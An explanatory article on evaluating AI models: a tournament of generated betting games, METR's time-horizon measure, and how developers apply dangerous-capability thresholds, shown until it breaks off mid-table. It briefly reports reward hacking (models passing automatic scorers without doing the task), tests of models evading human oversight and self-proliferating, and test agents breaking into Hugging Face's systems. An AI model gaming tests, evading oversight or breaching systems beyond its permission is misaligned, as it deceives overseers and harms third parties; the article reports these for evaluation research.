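One of these games uses a deck of eight cards: a ten, jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each of the two players starts with ten chips, puts three in the pot and receives three cards. Certain hands give a player a secret role and a look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first round of betting, players can stake as much as they have. Each player may then peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 per cent chance of paying a chip for it. Both players then draw a card and begin a second round of betting, in which stakes are fixed at one chip.

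If either player then holds a pair, both secretly choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff", and their choices together determine who pays whom. If Alice has a king, each player may also swap a random card with the other. The higher total wins the pot. A pair of jacks adds three points, and each king, nominally worth 13, loses three and so counts as 10.

Good play requires looking ahead. Once both players have drawn their fourth card, the deck is empty, so each can work out the other's whole hand by elimination. Spending a chip to peek just before that draw is therefore a waste.

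Shadarevian and colleagues measured five properties of each game by having simple programs play it many times:

- **State space:** how many different situations a player can face.
- **Temporal contingency:** how much the best action depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds.
- **Opponent dependence:** how much the best action depends on who the opponent is.
- **Information:** how much a player gains by taking their own cards into account.
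- **Precision:** how much a player loses by choosing an action close to the best one.

Twelve models competed in a tournament of 50 games, chosen to differ as much as possible on an earlier version of these measures. Paired models played each deal twice, swapping seats, to reduce the effect of lucky cards. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know who their opponent was. The tournament produced 40,412 usable matches.

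GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close enough behind that their order is uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips below average, while the next-weakest model, Qwen 3.5, was only 0.55 below.

### How much a model's strength depends on the game

Shadarevian and colleagues also estimated each model's strength on each game separately. They split the variance in these 600 estimates into a part due to overall strength and a part due to the model-by-game interaction. Luck inflates the interaction because each estimate comes from a limited number of deals. They estimated this noise by resampling the deals and subtracted it.

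| Variance component | All twelve models | Without Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strength | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Interaction before correction | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Noise in the interaction | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Interaction after correction | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Interaction divided by overall strength | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 95 per cent interval for this ratio | 0.20 to 0.54 | 0.14 to 1.31 |

Subtracting the noise changes the ratios a great deal. The first version of the paper, which covered nine models and did not subtract it, gave ratios of 0.49 with Llama and 1.29 without Llama.

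Llama 3.3 alone accounts for about three quarters of the variance in overall strength. An evaluator could tell that it is weak with fewer than 50 games, so the column without it is a better guide to comparing the other models. That column's interval is wide, however, so the interaction could be anywhere from a small fraction of the differences in overall strength to somewhat larger than them.

With this ratio, the usual formula for averages over tasks gives the reliability of a ranking from one or more games:

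| Number of games | All twelve models | Without Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.83) | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.88) |
| 5 | 0.94 (0.90 to 0.96) | 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) |
| 10 | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.98) | 0.94 (0.88 to 0.99) |

So one game gives a rough ranking, and ten give a good one. These figures assume enough deals to remove luck. At the tournament's number of deals per game, the reliability of one game would be only about 0.6 with Llama included and 0.4 without it.

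Even so, the models were far more consistent than job candidates at assessment centres. In the US government centre with paired assessors, the variance that depended on the exercise was 3.4 times the variance in general performance. That ratio is ten times the one for the twelve models. Some of this difference comes from the choice of test takers and tasks. The models range from an old open model to some of the strongest available, while the candidates were all applying for the same job. A role play also differs from an in-tray exercise far more than one betting game differs from another.

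The formula may understate how well a few games rank the models, for two reasons. Shadarevian and colleagues chose games that differed from one another, and games drawn at random would probably rank the models more similarly. The interaction also includes changes in the size of the gaps between models, even when the models' order stays the same. In the third of games with the lowest temporal contingency, the best and worst models were 1.8 chips apart, compared with 5.0 in the highest third.

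Shadarevian and colleagues checked the ranking by drawing random subsets of the 50 games. The median correlation with the full ranking was 0.89 for subsets of five games and 0.94 for subsets of twelve. One in twenty of the five-game subsets gave a correlation of 0.68 or less, so an unlucky choice of five games could still mislead. These correlations are slightly too high because each subset is part of the full set.

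Changing the scoring rule altered the ranking more than leaving out most of the games usually did. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked models by how often they won instead of how many chips they won, the new ranking correlated with the original at only 0.77. Models that often won small pots moved up. Adding more games would not remove this method effect. There was good reason to prefer chips here, though, because the models were told to win as many as possible.

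A low score on one game can also come from good reasoning. In a game with three cards, one rule reveals who holds the queen. The equilibrium strategy for the other player is to bet with a king and bluff with a jack 9 times out of 13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed, but Llama 3.3 called every bet when it held the queen, so Astra lost six chips per bluff. Astra's strength on this game was 0.95 chips below average, although it ranked first overall. Like a person who guesses 0 in the two-thirds game, Astra made the mistake of playing the equilibrium strategy against an opponent that did not.

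### New games, with and without betting

The reliability of 0.97 for ten games applies only to games of the same kind. To test whether the ranking holds for other games, Shadarevian and colleagues had ten of the models play three more sets. The first was ten new games from the same generator. The second was ten generated card games without betting, in which players draft cards or play them for their effects. The third was six games built separately: three card games, a board game on hexagons with hidden areas, a market in which firms compete over several rounds, and a contract negotiation.

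| New games | Correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten new betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Card game with secret objectives | 0.88 |
| Card game of drafting | 0.66 |
| Card game of timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
| Board game | 0.79 |
| Market | 0.78 |
| Negotiation | 0.82 |
| All six separately built games, averaged | 0.95 |

Shadarevian and colleagues fixed their predictions for the ten new betting games before any match, so they could not choose the analysis to suit the result. The six separately built games are more informative about general strategic ability because they share fewer rules with the original 50. In the market and the negotiation, both sides can gain, so playing like a good poker player is not enough to succeed.

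Averaging over these six games hides a fair amount of disagreement between them. In the published scores, the correlation between two games ranges from 0.47 to 0.85 and averages 0.68. Among the five strongest models, the average is only about 0.28, though much of that disagreement may be luck, since there are only five models and few matches per game. Single games therefore agree largely because they separate strong models from weak ones. An evaluator can learn little from the board game about which of two leading models negotiates better.

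All the games also ran on one engine, which presented rules and choices in much the same way, so a model that reads long, precise rulebooks well would have an advantage in every game. Six games are too few to represent strategic situations in general, and none had more than two players, so no model had to form or break an alliance.

### Strategic skill or general ability

The ranking could hold across games only because some models are better at nearly everything, as they are on most leaderboards. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this with LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. LMArena's ranking correlated at 0.75 with the 50-game ranking and at 0.72 with strength on the six separately built games. With LMArena scores held constant, the 50-game ranking still correlated with strength on the six games at 0.90 (95 per cent interval 0.34 to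 1.00). In the test planned in advance, which used only the three games finished by then, the same correlation was 0.98 (0.76 to 1.00).

This shows that the games measure something LMArena does not, but that something could still be general ability. People's votes depend on style and helpfulness as well as competence, so LMArena is an imperfect measure of general ability, and holding it constant removes only part of that ability's effect. Suppose that the games measured only general ability, with each set correlating with it at 0.975, and that LMArena correlated with it at 0.75. This would produce correlations very close to the real ones: about 0.95 between the two sets of games, 0.73 between each set and LMArena, and 0.89 between the two sets with LMArena held constant.

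A stronger test would control for a general factor estimated from many benchmarks. If scores on the 50 games still predicted strength on the other six, the evidence for a specifically strategic ability would be much better.

Results from another suite correlated much less with those from the same website, formerly called Chatbot Arena. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) has models play challenges modelled on the television series *Squid Game*, and reports a correlation of 0.37. The researchers suggest that performance in changing situations may be largely separate from performance on ordinary tests, but unreliable scores would also lower the correlation.

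### Looking for separate strategic abilities

If strategic reasoning consisted of several abilities, two models of equal average strength should do well on different sorts of game. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated how the strength of each of the twelve models changed as one of the five properties increased and the other four stayed the same. Eleven of the 60 estimated slopes were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and six of those were for temporal contingency.

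The six strongest models all had positive slopes on temporal contingency, and the six weakest all had negative ones, so games high in this property mostly widened the existing gaps between models. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-ranked model, was a possible exception. It gained ground on games where a player's own cards mattered more, by 0.19 chips per standard deviation.

A factor analysis of how each model's strength varied from game to game found one common factor, which accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. Noise alone would rarely have produced a factor above 33 per cent. The second factor accounted for 16 per cent, which noise could explain. In games that scored high on the first factor, strong models did better than usual and weak ones did worse, so this factor also reflects how far apart the models were in each game. With 50 games and 12 models, the analysis could easily have missed smaller,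 separate abilities.

The names of the properties can also mislead. Temporal contingency also rises when the best action depends on cards the player can't see, so a high score doesn't always mean that a game requires planning. Shadarevian and colleagues give the example of a game whose only move is a bet on a hidden coin, which requires no planning but gets the highest possible score. The first version of the paper used six properties with different definitions, and "brittleness", not "temporal depth", was the only one on which all three top models pulled further ahead. Conclusions about what strong models are good at therefore depend on how researchers define the properties.

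The tournament was a weak test of anticipating an opponent. Each match was one deal against an unknown player, so a model could learn almost nothing about its opponent. In simulations with simple programs, the particular pairing of the two sides' strategies typically accounted for only 0.06 per cent of the variance in results. When Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against fixed programs, the models won about 0.7 chips more per game if they were shown the program's strategy than if it was hidden, so they could use knowledge of an opponent when they had it. The absence of a separate opponent-modelling factor is therefore poor evidence that no such ability exists.

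Shadarevian and colleagues also had an AI grader score the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves, from 0 to 3, on opponent modelling, use of private information and depth of planning. This is much the same job an assessor does at an assessment centre. A model got a 3 for planning if it worked through two or more conditional plans for later in the game.

An extra point for using private information was associated with 1.15 more chips in the third of games where information mattered most than in the other games. An extra point for planning was associated with 0.93 more chips in the third with the highest temporal contingency. Opponent modelling showed no such pattern. This is modest evidence that the grader distinguished between kinds of reasoning. But a model may write more about its hand when the hand decides the result, so the reasoning may not have caused the winnings.

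Four graders from three companies gave similar results on a smaller sample. As at the assessment centres, agreement between graders doesn't show that the scores reflect stable abilities. More relevant evidence would be a planning score in one game that predicts the model's planning score in another better than its opponent-modelling score does.

In the negotiation game, the models' own earnings correlated strongly with the 50-game ranking (0.82), but the total value the two sides created correlated less strongly (0.54). Claiming a large share of a deal may therefore take somewhat different skills from finding a deal that suits both sides, though ten models are too few to be sure.

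### Agreement between games in other suites

Other researchers have tested models on several existing games. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines planning problems, three board games, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy. The scores published in *SPIN-Bench* and *lmgame-Bench* make it possible to calculate how well models' scores agree across games.

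| Scores compared | Models | Average rank correlation between tasks | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadarevian and colleagues, six separately built games | 10 | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.85 |
| *lmgame-Bench*, five video games with a harness | 13 | 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.85 |
| Yao and colleagues, ratings from model-against-model play in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess | 14 | 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Yao and colleagues, planning, Hanabi and play against perfect or very strong programs | 9 | 0.31 | −0.39 to 0.80 |

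The first three averages are surprisingly similar given how different the games are. They are also much higher than most of the correlations for people playing different games. But all three groups of models include both weak and strong ones, which raises the correlations.

Most of the apparent contradiction in the last row comes from two of the five measures. One is how often a model's move in Connect Four was among the three best. The board has only seven columns, and every model scored between 70 and 87 per cent, so small differences decided the order. The other is how often a model drew against a perfect tic-tac-toe player. These scores are all multiples of ten per cent, so they probably come from only a few games. Scores on planning problems, chess and Hanabi correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.80, although only chess involves beating an opponent.

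Diplomacy gives better evidence of a task effect. Yao and colleagues tested six models on it with and without a negotiation phase. OpenAI's o1 finished with 37 regions without negotiation and 18 with it, while GPT-4o finished with 28 and 29. The correlation between the six models' rankings in the two versions was only 0.37. With so few models, luck may explain part of the change. But adding conversation to a game may change which models do well more than changing the cards or the board does, and none of the 50 generated games included conversation.

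Scores also depend on the harness. In *lmgame-Bench*, 40 per cent of results without a harness were no better than random play, often because the models misread the screen. With a harness that described the game in text and kept notes for the models, that share fell to about 13 per cent. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 1.0 to 6.0 when it received the positions of boxes and walls as text. Its low score had come from poor vision, so treating that score as a measure of planning would have greatly underestimated the model.

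Training experiments can show more directly than correlations whether games share a skill. *lmgame-Bench* trained a small Qwen model on simple Sokoban puzzles. The model's success rate then rose from 9.0 to 17.6 per cent on a simple version of Tetris, from 9.0 to 29.5 per cent on a two-dimensional block-stacking task, and from 7.0 to 19.1 per cent on a web-shopping task. Its school mathematics scores did not improve, but it already got about 90 per cent of those questions right. Its scores on a database task fell. These results suggest that the puzzles share some skill that the database task does not need. However, scores on a text version of the block-stacking problem did not improve, so the shared skill may be handling grids rather than planning.

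What a model carries over from games to other tasks may also depend on the training method. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained another small Qwen model on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The training gave extra weight to games in which an AI grader judged the model's reasoning to be general (such as calculating an expected value) rather than specific to the game (such as "King beats Queen"). The model scored 76 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, five percentage points higher than a model trained on the same games with rewards only for winning.

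## Task length as a measure of autonomy: the METR time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time it takes a skilled person. This unit is easier to understand than chips or percentage points for someone who doesn't know the test. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. People often take this growth as a sign that AI systems can plan further ahead.

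### Timing people and fitting a curve

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

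Each AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the model's strength, and β is how much the log odds of success fall each time t doubles. This is the simple formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of t in place of a question's difficulty.

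Suppose a model completes 65 per cent of one-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its log odds are +0.62 at one hour and −0.62 at four. Task length doubles twice between one hour and four, so the log odds fall by 0.62 per doubling and reach zero at two hours. The model's time horizon is therefore two hours, the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. On the same curve, it has an 80 per cent chance at about 25 minutes and a 22 per cent chance at eight hours.

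A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing the horizon alone isn't enough to predict which of these groups a new task would fall into.

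### The latest figures and what has become harder to measure

In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizons of public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, public models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

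The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that even a larger suite was nearly saturated. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people try each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

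The other difficulty is work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving at the first task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

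### Horizons for other kinds of task

If the time horizon measured a general capacity for long work, it should be similar across different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks, using public scores and the available information on how long people take to do the tasks.

| Domain | Horizon of the best systems in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
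| Science questions, mathematics contests, software, competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The horizon clearly depends on the domain, so a two-hour horizon in software is no reason to expect one elsewhere. Some of the gap between domains may come from the interface rather than the work. The OSWorld paper traced 75 per cent of failures on its test of computer use to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have nothing to do with planning. METR points out that this might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure as text.

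These gaps do not by themselves rule out a common ability, because computer use could be harder for every model without changing how the models rank. The question for trait measurement is whether models with relatively long horizons in one domain also have them in another. METR instead compared the trends of the best systems, and similar trends could also come from general progress.

The comparison is also based on less data than the original measure. For many benchmarks METR had only an overall percentage, so it assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as in its own suite. Where it could estimate the rate, it excluded benchmarks on which, for most models, the odds of failure rose by less than 28 per cent each time task length doubled. Excluding them was sensible, because a time horizon means little if length barely affects success, but it means the similar growth rates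 come only from domains where length was known or assumed to matter.

Video was the clearest exception. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 per cent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure is a poor measure of its ability to do long work. The length of the relevant part of a video also had little effect. When METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points each time that length doubled, and the true change could have been zero.

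METR had no human times here, so it used the length of the video instead. A person can skip to the part of a video that matters, so the result doesn't show that human time would have failed to predict success. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, since the questions stay about the same length. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job also didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, even though the work resembles METR's own tasks.

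### Passing the tests and doing usable work

An automatic scorer checks only what its author thought to check. METR looks for reward hacks, in which a model passes without really doing the task, and has several people review suspicious runs. But work done without reward hacking can also pass and still be unusable. In follow-up research, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

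*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests on the software benchmark SWE-bench, citing poor code quality and breaches of project conventions. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length in the invented example, the model's success rate would always be below 50 per cent, so it would have no 50 per cent horizon.

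That calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because reviewers would find less to object to in very short tasks. Reviewers would also reject some human solutions. METR's human times come from attempts that passed the same automatic scorers, so they may be too short for work that a maintainer would accept. A fair comparison would put both human and AI solutions through the same review.

Tests on companies' own work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite.

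In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure this gap by estimating METR horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's index and comparing them with horizons that OpenAI and Google had calculated from internal work. At 80 per cent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models.

The gap is probably real, but these ratios are not a reliable measure of its size. Naam extrapolated the METR figures rather than measuring them, and an 80 per cent horizon is sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a quarter of the internal tasks were impossible because of a missing file or permission, even a perfect model would have no 80 per cent horizon. The human times may also differ, because METR times people who are new to a project. An employee who knows the code could do the same work faster, so the same task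 would count as shorter inside the company.

### A statistical check of the plot

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They propose five questions for judging whether a horizon measures what people want it to measure:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real tasks that matter?
2. Do one difficulty for each task and one ability for each AI model describe the results well, or would more numbers fit significantly better?
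3. Does human time have a clear meaning that stays the same across tasks, and is it measured well?
4. Does human time predict how difficult a task is for AI?
5. Does the same increase in human time mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answers to the first three questions are yes and test only the last two. They first estimate how difficult each task is for AI and plot that difficulty against human time. If human time predicts difficulty well, the line through the points should rise steeply. A second plot shows each AI model's estimated chance of success on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the curves for two lengths nearly overlap, the difference in length has little effect on success.

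The time a task took humans predicted its difficulty well across the whole suite, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's plot.

To allow for this flat stretch, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. The curve beat the straight line on all 12 of their measures of how well each predicted results on unseen groups of tasks. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the flat stretch is mainly a reason to reconsider the older part of the trend.

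Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the improved time horizons from the same analysis did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have inadvertently measured this ability instead of a length of time. On that reading, a longer horizon means that a model is better at METR's suite as a whole, but not necessarily that it can handle longer work.

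They did not test their second question, which matters most for planning because a single number could not represent separate abilities for planning and coding. Their data contain a hint that one number isn't enough. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. Some of the excess arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for every model. But Nguyen and Fithian also added a term for repeated attempts, because one ability per model and one difficulty per task do not fully describe how a particular model performs on a particular task. They don't report the size of this model-by-task interaction.

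### Long tasks and long plans

METR's definition of a task partly supports reading the time horizon as a measure of planning. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that loses track of its earlier work will probably fail at such a task.

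But a model can also get a longer horizon by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a two-hour task has 100 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model with a 50 per cent chance of finishing must get each step right about 99.3 per cent of the time. If its error rate per step halves, it can complete 200 steps with the same chance of success, and its horizon doubles to four hours, even if its planning hasn't improved. METR credits a version of this argument to the philosopher Toby Ord, who noted that it implies an exponential curve instead of a logistic one. The argument assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake, but recovering is a large part of debugging.

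Long tasks can also require more specialised knowledge. A model that knows nothing about programming graphics processors will fail the eight-hour Python task however well it plans. METR suspects that the hard questions in LiveCodeBench, a competitive-programming benchmark, are harder in ways besides length. Some short tasks are also difficult for AI. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes a time when the best systems completed just over 40 per cent of OSWorld's computer tasks, while people completed about 73 per cent, with a median time of under two minutes. Attributing success on long tasks or failure on short ones to planning ability therefore requires other evidence.

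### A common scale and a steady trend

Human time is useful mainly because it puts very different models on one scale. A benchmark that could separate GPT-2 from GPT-3 would be useless for comparing current models, but a suite of tasks that take people from seconds to many hours can measure both old and new models. Human time is also a familiar measure, since most people have some idea of what a day's work involves.

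Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such measure has equal units. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody knows whether doubling a horizon always represents the same improvement in capability. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example. The objection counts against calling one model a bigger leap than another, or saying that capability itself has grown exponentially. Researchers can still use horizons to rank models and report that horizons have grown exponentially.

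The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changes less because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. But an error that affects only long tasks would change it. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

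Changing the tasks has a larger effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a bigger suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which implies a 17-fold increase over a year instead of a tenfold one. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, although the best models of 2025 had horizons in that range. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models approach the limit of the suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

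Forecasters rely heavily on the trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the measure, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Such forecasts are becoming difficult to check. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, a METR staff member guessed that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that colleagues could create tasks to measure horizons that long. November's figure of 27 hours comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't show whether the guess was right.

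A forecast for software may also be wrong for other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

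## Dangerous-capability thresholds: what is inferred from a set of tasks

Forecasters use time horizons to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, while developers have to decide whether a particular model has already reached it. Several developers publish safety frameworks for this purpose, in which they set capability thresholds for abilities that would make a model too dangerous without stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these voluntary frameworks have become a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

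### Planning and autonomy in three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with thresholds called High and Critical. Planning is not a category of its own, but it is part of the definitions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help.
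- It can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The second condition is a fair description of strategic planning. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

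Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless further mitigations are in place. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the latest update merged the risks from misaligned models with those from models that do machine-learning research. Long-range autonomy matters for both, and Google DeepMind was already testing for it in 2024, when its test suite for Gemini models covered self-proliferation, the ability to acquire resources and spread to other computers.

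Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, also requires the company to write risk reports and sets out how outside reviewers examine them.

A test of autonomy can be much narrower than the word suggests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, as a common benchmark for autonomous capabilities. Its examples for autonomous research are engineering tasks on which developers can compare a model's score with experts' solutions. Developers also test whether models can evade human oversight.

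### From test scores to safeguards

In August 2026, OpenAI found Astra's preliminary test results strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it strengthened its safeguards before finishing the tests. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold. It released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra.

| Step | OpenAI's case for Astra | Evidence needed to reach this step |
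|---|---|---|
| Task scores | Perfect score on exploiting known flaws; new attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Repeated runs, and checks that the model had not already seen the answers |
| Claimed ability | Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Similar results on different targets (convergent validity) |
| Effect in the world | Attackers, or the model acting without permission, could cause severe harm | Realistic tasks, and agreement between test results and real events |
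| Safeguards | Limited access, training to refuse, and monitoring that can stop a task | Tests of the safeguards themselves |

The perfect score came from ExploitBench, a benchmark of publicly known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws, public for at most a few months, in the browser component V8. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

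Inferring the claimed ability from these scores requires some generalisation. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI describes successful attacks on only a few. All the results concern the first condition, finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI did not need to show that Astra could meet the second, devising a strategy from a high-level goal, because either condition is enough. If a model failed the first condition, whether it met the threshold would depend on the evidence about strategy.

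Discriminant validity matters less for a decision about a dangerous-capability threshold than it does for an assessment centre. If Astra is good at exploiting flaws only because it is good at everything, it is just as dangerous. An evaluator would need to separate general ability from this specific skill in order to forecast which other models will be dangerous, or to say which ability a low score rules out.

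OpenAI has evidence from a real event for the next step, from ability to harm. Earlier in 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents with this sort of skill can do real damage, but it does not measure what Astra could do, because Astra was not involved.

A capability test provides no evidence that the safeguards work. As evidence for its cybersecurity restrictions, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get round them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test has the same weakness as the capability tests, because it uses a fixed set of attempts to represent everything attackers might try. Safeguards are also expensive. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20 per cent extra computing, so a test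 that wrongly put a model over the threshold would waste money.

### What developers infer from a low score

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to assess dangerous capabilities. Developers can use each to argue that a model is safe enough, but each argument depends on a different assumption.

| Assessment | What developers test | What they infer from a low score | What has to be true |
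|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Whether the model scores below an older one that they judged safe | The new model is no more dangerous | Models rank alike on the tests and on dangerous tasks |
| Bottleneck | A skill that experts think an attack requires | The attack is still out of reach | The skill is necessary, and the test measures it |
| Threat simulation | A large part of the attack itself, with safe substitutes | The model gives attackers little help | The simulation resembles the real attack |

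OpenAI's biology tests are bottleneck assessments. For the High threshold, it asks whether a model could help a novice create a known threat, and it expects practical laboratory skill to be one of the main obstacles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Ability and format | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
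| Virology troubleshooting | Laboratory skill, multiple choice | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
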